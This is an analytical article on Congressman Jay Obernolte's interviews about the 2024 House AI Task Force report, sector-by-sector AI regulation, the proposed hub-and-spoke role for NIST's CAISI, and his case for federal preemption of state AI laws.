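# Jay Obernolte's Interviews on the House AI Task Force and Federal Preemption of State AI Laws

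## The task force, its report and the interviews

Jay Obernolte is a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from California. In 2024 he chaired the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary group of 24 members that studied how Congress should respond to AI and published its final report on 17 December. In interviews and public talks in 2024 and 2025, he explained the report and argued that agencies that already regulate a field, such as medicine or aviation, should oversee AI in that field, and that federal law should override some of the AI laws that states have been passing. His support for overriding state laws drew him into a fight in 2025 over a proposed ten-year halt to state AI laws, and then led to bills of his own in 2026.

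Obernolte earned a master's degree in AI in 1997, ran FarSight Studios, a video game developer he had founded at 20, and served in the California state assembly before winning election to Congress in 2020, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025). He was the only sitting member with an advanced degree in AI, according to the notes to *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation*, a podcast episode from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. As a state legislator, he championed a major data privacy measure.

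### The task force

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the task force in February 2024. Each appointed twelve members from committees that deal with AI-related issues, according to a release from Jeffries's office, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*. Obernolte was officially chairman and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, co-chair, though reporters often call both men co-chairs. Johnson and Jeffries asked the group to explore how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI and what safeguards the country might need against current and emerging threats. Seven of the 24 members came from California, where most of the advanced AI laboratories are.

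Obernolte described his plans in Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*, an interview from the week after the first meeting. He said the "number one task" was to produce a report by the end of the year that set out a regulatory framework. He wanted to hold some sessions in private, so that members would feel free to ask questions that might "expose a little bit of hesitancy or ignorance", and others as ordinary hearings with witnesses. He said members had discussed at the first meeting whether the country should adopt a broad new licensing scheme, as he said Europe had done, or give existing regulators more power. That question was still open in early 2024, and the report later answered it firmly.

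The group held 25 hearings and roundtables over ten months, with witnesses from industry, civil society and government. Obernolte did not run meetings by seniority and party, as Congress usually does, and he had the members to dinner at his home on Capitol Hill. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat on the task force, told Bloomberg Government that this made for "a pretty collaborative environment". Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said Obernolte did not push his own conclusions on colleagues. Members have reasons to speak well of a chairman they will work with again, but the praise is more credible because these two agree on little else. Some sessions were closed, and outsiders could learn what members thought of them only from the report and from what members later told reporters. The chairman's interviews therefore carry more weight than such interviews usually do.

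### What the report is

The report's recommendations are not binding. Only Congress can turn them into law, and the Congress that commissioned the report had about two weeks left when it came out. At the press conference on the day of publication, Obernolte called the report "only the beginning" and said it would be effective only when future Congresses carried out some of its recommendations, according to FedScoop's *House AI task force releases final report*. A few weeks later he called it "a giant to-do list for future Congresses".

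Published counts of the report's recommendations differ. Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, quote the report's own tally of 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, across 253 pages. The law firm Steptoe also counted 66 findings but only 85 recommendations. Obernolte's "over 60" findings and "over 80" recommendations fit either count. The 89 figure is preferable because it comes from the report itself.

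Steptoe lists the seven guiding principles that come before the report's chapters. Under them, Congress should first ask whether a problem raised by AI is new or an old one that existing law covers. It should encourage innovation and protect the public from the harm AI can do. Government should use AI in its own work. Oversight should stay with the agencies that already regulate each field, which the task force called a "sectoral regulatory structure". Lawmakers should proceed in small steps and make policy that puts people first.

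The chapters each cover a subject: government use of AI, federal preemption of state law, data privacy, national security, research and standards, civil rights, education and work, intellectual property, content authenticity, open and closed systems, energy, small business, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. One of Obernolte's two policies is a principle of the whole report, while preemption has a single chapter, in which the task force found benefits and drawbacks and recommended study.

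Most of the recommendations ask Congress to explore, examine, support or monitor something, but a few are more specific. The task force wanted federal agencies to give people plain-language notice, and a way to appeal, when an AI system has "substantively and meaningfully augmented" a decision about them. It endorsed no bills by name, even though some of its members had written bills on the same subjects. Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024) lists several that went unmentioned, including the AI Grand Challenges Act, which Obernolte and Lieu had sponsored, and Yvette Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies report their assessments of bias. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the task force, told FedScoop that earlier drafts had named individual bills. Naming them had led to disputes over language and become counterproductive. Foster said the final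 recommendations were mostly about "flagging issues that Congress may want to consider getting involved in".

Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws* (2025) notes that the members approved the recommendations unanimously, and Obernolte could fairly present the report as bipartisan. But the twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats agreed on which questions Congress should take up and left many of the answers for later, which limits how much their agreement proves. Obernolte defended the choice at the press conference: "We think we've got some runway to be able to work through those issues."

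### Five legal terms

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. If Congress made the safety testing of AI models a purely federal matter, California could no longer enforce its own testing rules.

Congress can also preempt state law in part, by setting a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a federal minimum that states may exceed. If a floor required employers to tell job applicants that software had screened them, a state could also require an explanation of the result. A ceiling is a federal maximum, so if the same notice rule were a ceiling, the state could not require the explanation. Under a floor, companies can face a different rule in each state that chooses to exceed it. A ceiling stops states from giving their residents more protection than Congress has.

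Under sectoral regulation, the agency that already regulates a field also oversees the use of AI in that field. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, including those that contain AI.

Obernolte's case for preemption starts from Congress's constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce, which is trade across state lines. A California company engages in interstate commerce when it sells a chatbot subscription to a customer in Ohio.

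### The interviews

Much of the best-known record of what Obernolte said consists of quotations chosen by reporters, which show his wording but seldom the question he was answering or any qualification that may have followed. Examples include *Road to Responsible AI* (2024), from the Washington radio station WTOP, and Route Fifty's *Lawmaker favors ‘issue by issue’ approach to AI regulation* (2025), based on an interview on the sidelines of a mapping software conference. Nextgov's *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation* (2025) covers his talk at a summit of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. Axios presented its February 2025 interview as a selection of "key quotes".

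Two reports date from May 2025, when the House was considering the proposed ten-year moratorium on states enforcing AI-specific laws. One is a story by the nonprofit publication NOTUS, carried by Stocktonia, a California news site. The other, Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025), reports an interview on the same proposal.

Other appearances were recorded. *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force*, from the Ripon Society, a Republican-leaning policy organization, pairs long written quotations with a video. Barbara Humpton, the head of Siemens USA, released both a podcast and a lightly edited transcript (*A balanced vision for regulating AI*). POLITICO's *Obernolte* is a podcast taped before an audience, Washington Post Live's *Rep. Jay Obernolte on why bipartisan regulation is essential* (2025) is a public conversation, and The Hill's *Rep. Obernolte (R-CA) discusses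 L.A. protests and Artificial Intelligence* is a NewsNation television interview. The latest is a 2026 podcast from UC Riverside. Headlines and episode summaries are poor evidence of what a speaker argued. The full title of the POLITICO episode, for example, continues "Sorry, California. DC will set the AI agenda", which may not be how Obernolte would have put it.

| Date | Occasion | Record | Subject |
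|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Interview with Fox News | Reported quotations | Plans for the task force |
| 2024 | Live taping at POLITICO's AI & Tech Summit | Recording | AI bills in the House |
| November 2024 | Interview with WTOP | Written account with quotations | Sectoral regulation, deepfakes |
| 17 December 2024 | Press conference, covered by FedScoop and Axios | Reported quotations | The report |
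| 2 January 2025 (published) | Interview with Bloomberg Government | Reported quotations | His background, plans for the new Congress |
| 11 February 2025 | Interview with Axios at the State of the Net conference | Selected quotations | A select committee, federal spending |
| February 2025 | Remarks on stage at State of the Net, covered by Route Fifty | Reported quotations | State laws and preemption |
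| February 2025 | Interview with Route Fifty at the FedGIS Conference | Reported quotations | Preemption issue by issue |
| February 2025 | Talk to The Ripon Society | Written quotations and video | The report, a select committee |
| 26 February 2025 | Washington Post Live | Recording | AI and US competitiveness |
| 2 April 2025 | Information Technology Industry Council summit, covered by Nextgov | Reported quotations | Sectoral regulation, state laws |
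| May 2025 | Interview with NOTUS, carried by Stocktonia | Reported quotations | The moratorium |
| 20 May 2025 | Interview with Privacy Daily | Reported account | The moratorium and consumer protection |
| Mid-2025 | NewsNation interview, hosted by The Hill | Video | The moratorium |
| 2025 | Siemens USA podcast with Humpton | Recording and edited transcript | AI regulation and manufacturing |
| 21 October 2025 | CSIS AI Policy Podcast | Recording with time-stamped summary | The report; preemption from 40:32 |
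| 12 May 2026 | UC Riverside podcast | Recording | The report, federal and state roles |

Obernolte often repeats his examples. When the same one appears in outlets that interviewed him separately, it is unlikely that one reporter distorted it. The repetitions also show where he used an example to make a new point. In November 2024, discussing federal over-regulation, he told WTOP that it could hurt "two guys trying to start the next Google in a garage somewhere". The following February, in remarks at State of the Net reported by Route Fifty, he used the garage founders again, but this time the obstacle was fifty different sets of state rules.

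### The select committee that did not come

On the day the report came out, Obernolte was already talking with Johnson about whether the task force would continue into the next Congress. By February 2025 he wanted something more durable, and he told Axios that he was pushing for a select committee on AI. The House sets up select committees for particular subjects, alongside its standing committees, which have permanent authority over their fields.

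His reason came from the task force's work. He told The Ripon Society that he had been surprised by how many committees AI regulation involves. He said the report covered matters belonging to nearly every policy committee, and just about all of them would have to act together to carry it out. The difficulty follows partly from the approach he favors. If the drug regulator handles AI in medicine and the financial regulators handle it in banking, AI policy is split among the committees that oversee those agencies. "I think we need a nucleus to jumpstart that," he said. Ami Bera, a California Democrat who had served on the task force and spoke at the same event, said that members of both parties had unanimously hoped for such a body.

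The standing committees resisted. Obernolte told Axios that they felt "like we want to steal their jurisdiction away, which we're not trying to do". He proposed that AI bills start in the select committee and then go to the usual committees, two or three at once if necessary. "I just think we need a nucleus to get it launched," he said. Under that plan, the select committee would have drafted bills and built support for them, and the standing committees would have kept their power to change or stop them. The request was modest, though a standing committee could reasonably suspect that whoever writes the first draft of a bill decides much of its content.

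House leaders did not renew the task force, Stocktonia reported in May 2025, and by then no one had introduced a comprehensive bill to regulate AI development in the new Congress. Bera told NOTUS that this inaction was why so many states were writing their own laws. Obernolte still chaired the research and technology subcommittee of the House science committee. He also sat on the Committee on Energy and Commerce, and the moratorium appeared in that committee's part of the budget bill that May.

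## Why Obernolte wants each sector's regulator to oversee AI

Obernolte has made the same case for sectoral regulation, with small variations, since late 2024. It runs in four steps:

1. The risk of an AI system depends on its use. He told The Ripon Society in February 2025 that something "unacceptably risky" in a medical device might be harmless in a video game.
2. Existing agencies know their fields. In a 2025 conversation with Humpton, he said it would be "a lot easier to teach the FDA", the Food and Drug Administration, about AI than to teach a new body what the FDA has learned over decades about keeping patients safe.
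3. These agencies already regulate AI, so it is wrong to call AI unregulated. His evidence, in the WTOP interview of November 2024, was that the FDA had processed more than a thousand applications for AI in medical devices.
4. A new AI agency, or one general law like the European Union's, would therefore be a mistake. He told both The Ripon Society and Humpton that Europe had taken "the wrong approach".

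### Risk and use

The first step in Obernolte's argument is that an AI model's risk depends on how it is used. He put this most briefly in February 2026: "Same model, two different deployments, completely different risk profiles." His slogan for it is that government should regulate outcomes, not tools. *"Regulate AI Outcomes, Not AI Tools." Congressman Shares Vision for AI Regulation* (2025), by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, reports his example from a conference, a diagnosis tool that might be fine in a workplace wellness app but not for diagnosing cancer.

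Oversight by each sector's regulator is clearly right for software with a narrow purpose. An image classifier that is wrong one time in fifty would annoy someone playing a video game, but the same error rate in medicine could kill a patient.

In his talk of 2 April 2025, reported by Nextgov, Obernolte also supported this approach by citing "the risk management framework that NIST put out last year" as showing that the risks of AI are "highly contextual". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In July 2024 it published a companion document on generative AI, which produces text and images. Obernolte probably meant the framework and got the year wrong, since he described a general guide to the risks of deployment. The companion would have supported his argument less well, because it places some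 risks at the level of a particular use and others in the model itself, and its list of risks includes easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons.

### What the agencies know, and the hub that would teach them the rest

The FDA is Obernolte's favorite example, but he also told Humpton that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already deals with AI in self-driving cars, and the Federal Aviation Administration with AI in aircraft electronics. At the Fisher Phillips conference, he added the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), for discrimination by hiring tools, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, for systems that monitor factory workers.

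The argument is strongest when the main difficulty is knowing what a failure would do to a patient or a passenger, and weaker when the difficulty is the AI itself. Bera, who is a physician, gave two examples at the Ripon event. An algorithm that a regulator approves today "could be totally different a year from now", and one that a health system has tested on patients in San Francisco may not work in a small rural hospital in Alabama. Regulators' decades of experience with devices that stay the same after approval do not solve either problem.

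Obernolte accepts the point. "We can't expect all of our sectoral regulators to be experts on AI," he said in the April 2025 talk. His remedy is a design that he calls "hub and spoke", in which the agencies are the spokes and a central body serves them all:

- The hub develops methods for testing AI models and keeps them in one repository.
- It provides regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for trying out a system that might prove harmful.
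- It maintains a pool of technical staff whom any agency can call on.
- Each agency applies this help to the products in its own field and decides what to allow under the powers it already has.

If a company asked the FDA to authorize a device that uses a language model to suggest diagnoses, the hub would supply tests of how often the model invents facts, and engineers who could interpret the results. The FDA would decide how much error is acceptable when a doctor relies on the answer. The aviation regulator could use many of the same tests, so the agencies would not have to "reinvent the wheel", as Obernolte put it.

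By early 2026 Obernolte wanted the hub to be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. At a House hearing that January, he called its evaluations "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. MeriTalk also reported that he made the same proposal on 5 February at a conference of Incompas, a telecommunications trade group. Whitford (2026) noted in *US Representative Obernolte calls for 'hub and spoke' AI legislation* that he contrasted the plan with Europe's "centralized" approach.

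The Biden administration had created the center as the AI Safety Institute, and Obernolte had already sponsored a House bill in 2024 to codify it, or give it a permanent basis in law. Baksh (2025), in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*, quoted him promising to try again. He thought it "unhealthy" for every new administration to start its own agency.

The White House's support for his plan is less clear. MeriTalk reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, agreed with Obernolte while testifying at the January hearing and called codifying CAISI an important part of the administration's agenda. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he stopped short of saying Obernolte's bill should codify it. In both accounts, Kratsios stressed work on standards, which is a smaller job than equipping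 every federal regulator to oversee AI.

The center's budget also suits a smaller role. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the Obernolte bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 would authorize $20 million a year, Roll Call (2026) reported. His broader draft from the same month would have the center do more than provide tools. It included $100 million a year and a "quasi-regulatory role" for the center, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

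### What the FDA's record proves

Obernolte's figure for medical devices was accurate when he first used it. The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized, and FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 of them in July 2025. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that 211 of these had been cleared since 28 September 2024, which leaves 1,036 from before that date, and Obernolte spoke in November. He was also counting applications, while the list includes only successful ones, and the FDA's page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the list is not comprehensive.

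Obernolte later overstated the number, telling the Incompas audience in February 2026 that the FDA had issued "thousands of permits". The FDA's list of AI-based devices had 1,451 entries in autumn 2025 and 1,614 a year later, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

The kinds of AI devices the FDA has authorized matter more than the number. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorizations and found that the AI most often took measurements from medical images. A later study, described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, found that growth was concentrated in specialties that rely on images, with little in many others. About 96% of the devices on the July 2025 list had come through 510(k) clearance, a route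 for products substantially equivalent to something already on the market. The Medical Futurist reported that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI or a large language model. The agency's record therefore shows that it can handle software built for one medical task, but gives little evidence of how it would handle the technology that prompted Congress to set up the task force. MedTech Dive (2026) describes generative AI and general-purpose models as a challenge that device regulators still face.

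The record is an even weaker guide to other fields. Obernolte told WTOP that no use of AI could be more consequential than a medical device, and that "yet the FDA is already having to navigate this space". This implies that if existing regulators can manage the most dangerous case, they can manage the rest. But Congress gave the FDA unusual powers because medical products are dangerous. A company generally needs the agency's permission before selling such a device. The EEOC can investigate complaints and sue employers, but it does not approve hiring software before anyone uses it, and no federal agency approves a chatbot before its release.

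Britain has tried a similar sectoral plan. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, criticized it in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), arguing that large parts of the economy, such as recruitment, have no regulator or only a partial one.

Obernolte replies that general law covers much of what is left. "For example, the use of AI to steal someone's money is already illegal," he said at Georgetown University in February 2025, according to the student newspaper The Hoya. This argument works for deliberate crimes, where police and prosecutors need better means of investigation more than a new offense. It works less well for unintended harm, as he acknowledged at the same event. He described a company that had used AI to screen résumés and said that decisions with such consequences deserve "a lot of extra scrutiny". Biased training data can produce unfair results without any malice,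 and he counted this among the cases that need legislation specific to AI. He is right that AI is already subject to some regulation, but the amount varies enormously by field, and medicine is among the most heavily regulated.

### The comparison with Europe

Throughout the interviews, Obernolte contrasted his approach with the EU's AI Act. He told Humpton that the Europeans had "centralized everything" and that companies would need "another license" from a new AI regulator for all but the lowest-risk uses. Don Beyer, a Democrat on the task force, also wanted to avoid what both saw as Europe's onerous bureaucracy.

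The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 looks rather different from this description, since it sorts AI mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. It also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Most other uses, such as AI in video games (the European Commission's standard example), carry almost no new obligations. The Act therefore treats Obernolte's two examples much as he would.

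There is no general license either. For most high-risk uses outside product safety law, including hiring, the company checks its own compliance. If a medical device contains AI and already needs an independent assessment, the same assessor checks the AI requirements during that assessment. National authorities, including existing product and financial regulators, handle much of the enforcement.

Obernolte has a better case on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. A new office in the European Commission oversees their developers, who must document their models and, for the most capable ones, test for serious risks and reduce them. The EU also wrote one set of requirements for all high-risk fields, whereas Obernolte would let each agency write its own. The two approaches differ in who writes the rules and who oversees model developers, but both sides agree that a medical device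 needs more scrutiny than a game.

### Many small laws

In March 2024, MeriTalk reported, Obernolte predicted that Congress would not pass "a 3,000-page bill" like the EU's AI Act, which actually fills 144 pages of the EU's official journal. He preferred "a bunch of bills every year for the next 10 years". Congress would start with near-term harms that are well understood and take longer over medium- and long-term ones, because it had more time to address them. At the press conference for the task force's report, he said it would be "foolish" to think Congress knew enough to pass one big bill and be done, and that he wanted "bite-sized pieces" instead, according to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024).

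Obernolte's main reason is that AI changes too fast for one law to keep up, and the history of the EU's AI Act supports this. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared the next year. But a general law can allow for some change. The AI Act lets the Commission add to the list of high-risk uses without a new law.

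The larger difficulty is that the plan needs several AI laws a year and fails if Congress passes hardly any. In the WTOP interview, Obernolte hoped Congress would pass the CREATE AI Act early, partly to show the public that it could act. The bill would give researchers and small companies access to data and computing power. According to MeriTalk, it was still in committee in January 2026, where it had been since the previous March. The plan also assumes that the long-term harms won't occur while Congress is still working on the others.

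He has since departed from it. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that is 269 pages long, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) called the draft "nearly all-encompassing".

### Models with no single use

Sectoral regulation works least well for general-purpose models. The same model can help a hospital, a bank and a teenager with homework, but its developer decides how to train, test and protect it before any of them uses it. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon has that ability regardless of which product it is used in. And no sector's regulator is responsible for preventing a thief from copying the model from the developer's servers.

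Markus Anderljung and colleagues developed this argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wrote that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, and that once the model is released, it is hard to prevent misuse or stop those abilities from spreading. They wanted developers of the most capable models to meet safety standards and report to the government, with some means of enforcement. These rules would regulate the tool, contrary to Obernolte's slogan.

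In the conversation with Humpton, Obernolte contrasted robot arms in a taped-off area of a factory, where little can go wrong, with a consumer chatbot. He asked whether the chatbot could "help someone build a biological weapon" or lead a teenager toward suicide. Because its uses are so open-ended, he said, "we have to worry about those things". He used this contrast to support the sectoral approach, which lets government treat the factory and the chatbot differently. But he did not say which agency would oversee the chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which might cover a company that misleads parents about its product's safety, but it is a poor fit for the risk of biological weapons.

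In his 2024 WTOP interview, Obernolte named disinformation, threats to national security, breaches of data privacy and cyber fraud as dangers of AI. He contrasted these with the answer he expected from average Americans, who he said would describe a "Terminator" film with an army of evil robots if asked about the worst that AI could do. He had a fair point about the films, but the worry about general-purpose models does not depend on robots. His own list also fits badly into sectors, because a fraud campaign run with a general-purpose model can hit banks, hospitals and pensioners at the same time.

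Obernolte was already thinking beyond the agencies on deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a person's image or voice. He told WTOP that everyone could agree that faking a politician's words is wrong, and that the hard part was "how do you articulate that in legislation?" If an opponent published a picture of Darth Vader with an arm around him, he said, it would be parody, and the test might be whether a reasonable person would believe it. These remarks suggest a better reply than the one he gave Humpton: agencies should handle what they can, and Congress should write specific laws for the gaps. Route Fifty reported that he similarly described the task force's report as an effort to fill the gaps that existing regulators leave.

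On that view, the development of the most capable models could be one more gap. By May 2026 the White House was reportedly planning to vet such models before release, as discussed in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate their developers directly, as his office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill suggests he no longer thought the sectoral agencies were enough.

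## Why Obernolte wants federal law to override some state AI laws

The task force took no side in its chapter on preemption. It wrote that federal law could "bring uniformity and clarity" and reduce compliance burdens, while state law offered flexibility, rules suited to different populations, and experiments that other lawmakers could learn from. It noted that Congress could override some state laws and leave others alone, and it recommended a study.

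Obernolte had already gone further in public on 4 December 2024, about two weeks before the report came out. MeriTalk reported that he told an audience on Capitol Hill that a patchwork of fifty different rules on what companies could deploy and what they had to test would be "destructive to innovation".

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, offered an explanation for the gap in *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), a podcast recorded the day after the report was published. He said he had testified to the task force in favor of a federal ceiling and got "a very icy reception". By his account, Obernolte had made preemption "a priority from day one" and Lieu "kind of gets this", but few other members were interested. Thierer had read nearly all of the more than 100 AI bills then before Congress and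 could not recall one that mentioned preemption. He thought the report had far too little about state laws, and he called its recommendation to study the issue "chickening out". Thierer was a disappointed advocate, but his account is plausible because the report needed every member's approval, so it could recommend only what the most reluctant members would accept.

Obernolte made his fuller case in February 2025, first on stage at the State of the Net conference in Washington and then in an interview with Route Fifty. He argued that AI is interstate commerce and so a matter for Congress, and that fifty sets of rules would hurt startups most. He cited data privacy as an example of what happens when Congress waits. He said states were acting because Congress had not, so Congress had to pass its own law. State of the Net named Maria Curi of Axios as his interviewer on stage, so the Axios quotations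 and Route Fifty's story from the conference probably come from the same conversation.

### What the commerce power settles

Obernolte said at State of the Net that AI is "very clearly an interstate commerce issue" and that national rules must therefore take precedence over state ones. He is right about most commercial AI. A developer usually trains a model once and sells access to it everywhere, so one state's rule about training affects customers in all the others. Thierer shares his conclusion but said on Frazier and colleagues' podcast that it was "legitimately hard to know" in some cases what interstate commerce means for algorithms.

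The Constitution allows Congress to regulate this trade but does not require it to. The commerce power also does not automatically void state laws where Congress has not legislated. Courts strike down such laws on commerce grounds mainly when a state favors its own companies over out-of-state ones, or when the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds the local benefit.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) shows how hard it is to overturn a state law because of its effects in other states. California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, although nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states. Producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms elsewhere, and the Supreme Court rejected their challenge. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that companies selling in several states must normally comply with the laws of each.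 An AI developer that challenged a state testing rule on the same grounds would probably lose too.

In written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), Thierer pointed out that courts can strike down excessively burdensome state laws but urged Congress not to wait for them. But the commerce argument establishes only that Congress may act. Obernolte still has to show that uniform rules are worth more than the protections and experiments states would lose.

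### Google's lawyers and the garage

Obernolte's main reason is the burden that differing state laws place on small companies. He said at State of the Net that Google has "buildings full of lawyers" who can cope with fifty sets of rules, but that two people starting a company in a garage don't have that help.

The argument is that compliance is a fixed cost, which is harder for a startup to bear than for a large company. Suppose it takes $20,000 of legal work to find out whether a state's AI law applies to a product and what it requires. Ten such laws would cost $200,000, a trivial sum for Google but possibly all the money a startup's founders have. In his testimony, Thierer said that state bills define "high risk" AI and "consequential" decisions differently and sort companies into categories such as developers, deployers, distributors and integrators. A startup that adapts another company's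 model to screen tenants might be a developer in one state and a deployer in the next, with different duties in each.

Solid cost figures are hard to find. Thierer's testimony cites two cost estimates by the policy analyst Will Rinehart but gives no figure from either. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, which opposes preemption and appears on the New York State Senate's website, complains that preemption's supporters "don't even bother to estimate" the costs. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, called the costs "a rounding error" for large companies. He added in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that he had seen no systematic evidence of state AI laws materially slowing innovation. But many of these laws are new, and evidence of a slowdown would take time to appear.

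Supporters often count bills instead. KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* cited a software industry group's count of more than 400 across 44 states in 2024, and Thierer put the number at more than 1,000 in September 2025. These counts show interest in regulating AI, but companies have to obey only the bills that become law. Governors also vetoed some of the most ambitious bills, including California's SB 1047, a safety bill for large AI models that Gavin Newsom rejected in 2024, and a broad Virginia bill that Glenn Youngkin rejected the following year.

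The strength of the garage argument depends on the law. It has little force against SB 1047, which would have applied to companies building the largest models and, as KQED put it, "not the wee startups". The law California passed in its place requires large AI companies to disclose their safety efforts, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

Colorado's 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring and housing was closer to what Obernolte feared. When Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former entrepreneur, signed the law, he wrote that it created "a complex compliance regime" for everyone developing or deploying AI in the state, with only "narrow exceptions for small deployers", according to Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*.

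The argument is therefore strong against broad laws on the use of AI but weak against laws on the most powerful models. Congress could also address much of the concern by standardizing definitions or exempting small companies, without overriding anything else in state law. ArcaMax reported that the draft bill Obernolte released in 2026 would override state laws on developing models but not those on using them. It would therefore do little for garage founders who build products on other companies' models.

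Thierer also warned that California and New York could end up setting AI policy for the whole country, because companies everywhere would follow the strictest large state. To the extent that this happens, the founders face one demanding standard instead of fifty different ones. Their problem would then be how strict the rules are, which an equally strict federal law would not solve.

### The lesson of data privacy

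Obernolte cites data privacy as a warning. Congress has never passed a general privacy law, despite public support and efforts by both parties, and many states have written their own. "We absolutely cannot allow that to happen on AI," he said at State of the Net.

The history of privacy legislation shows that delay makes preemption harder. Once a state has given its residents a right, its members of Congress have reason to resist a weaker federal law that would take it away. In 2022 a bipartisan privacy bill cleared a House committee but never reached a floor vote, partly because Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other Californians objected that it would weaken their state's protections. But the same history suggests that insisting on preemption can help defeat a federal bill.

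Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator behind California's AI safety bills, reached the opposite conclusion at the same conference a year later. Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026) reports that he listed privacy among the subjects on which Congress had failed and said that states must therefore step in. He called it "absurd" for Congress to do nothing and also forbid the states to act. The EFF, a digital rights group, argues that overriding stronger state privacy laws "hurts everyone" and that much of the same reasoning applies to AI.

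Neither Obernolte nor the EFF denies that Congress failed on privacy. Obernolte is concerned about businesses that must follow many state laws. The EFF worries that if federal law overrode the stronger state laws, people would lose their protection.

### Do the states want Congress to take over?

In the Route Fifty interview, Obernolte argued that many states passing AI laws were "very aware" that the job belonged to Congress, and he gave Polis and Wiener as examples.

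Polis's signing statement supports Obernolte's argument. In it, Polis asked for "a needed cohesive federal approach" and for Washington to "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*. Thierer's testimony quotes two other Democratic governors, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York, with similar worries about differing state rules.

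But if Congress did not act, Polis wanted Colorado's legislature to amend the law, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The legislature went further and replaced the law before it had taken effect. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported that Polis signed the new one on 14 May 2026. He called it "a model for the rest of the country", according to AM 1460 The Answer's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*. As Obernolte would have predicted, a state had passed a law that its own governor thought too burdensome. But Colorado then corrected the law without help from Congress, which is what defenders of state experiments would have predicted.

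Wiener supports less of the argument. Obernolte, who served with him in the California legislature, said Wiener had told him he felt "obligated" to propose AI rules because Congress had done so little. Consistent with this, Wiener told KQED in 2024, "I would love to have one unified, federal law that effectively addresses AI safety." Yet in February 2026, according to Route Fifty, he said California's new law would make a good national standard but not "the end or the exclusive approach". He would apparently accept a federal minimum standard that states could exceed.

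Wiener's frustration is evidence for a federal law more than for preemption, because a state legislator can want Congress to act without wanting it to stop the states from acting. Some state AI bills would make sense whatever Congress did, including a number that cover how state governments themselves use AI.

### "Something with nothing"

Obernolte said at State of the Net that "we can't preempt something with nothing," and he wanted Congress to give the states confidence that it could act.

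Taken literally, the claim is wrong. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) cites the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress sharply reduced federal regulation of airline rates, routes and services and barred states from regulating them instead, because it believed competition would serve passengers better than regulators had.

But Obernolte's rule is a good description of what Congress usually does. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists broadcasting, aviation, copyright, product labeling and medical devices as fields where Congress replaced state rules with federal ones. Even in aviation, the federal government kept its safety rules when it deregulated fares. Competition may hold down fares, but it does little to protect people from deepfakes made to defraud them.

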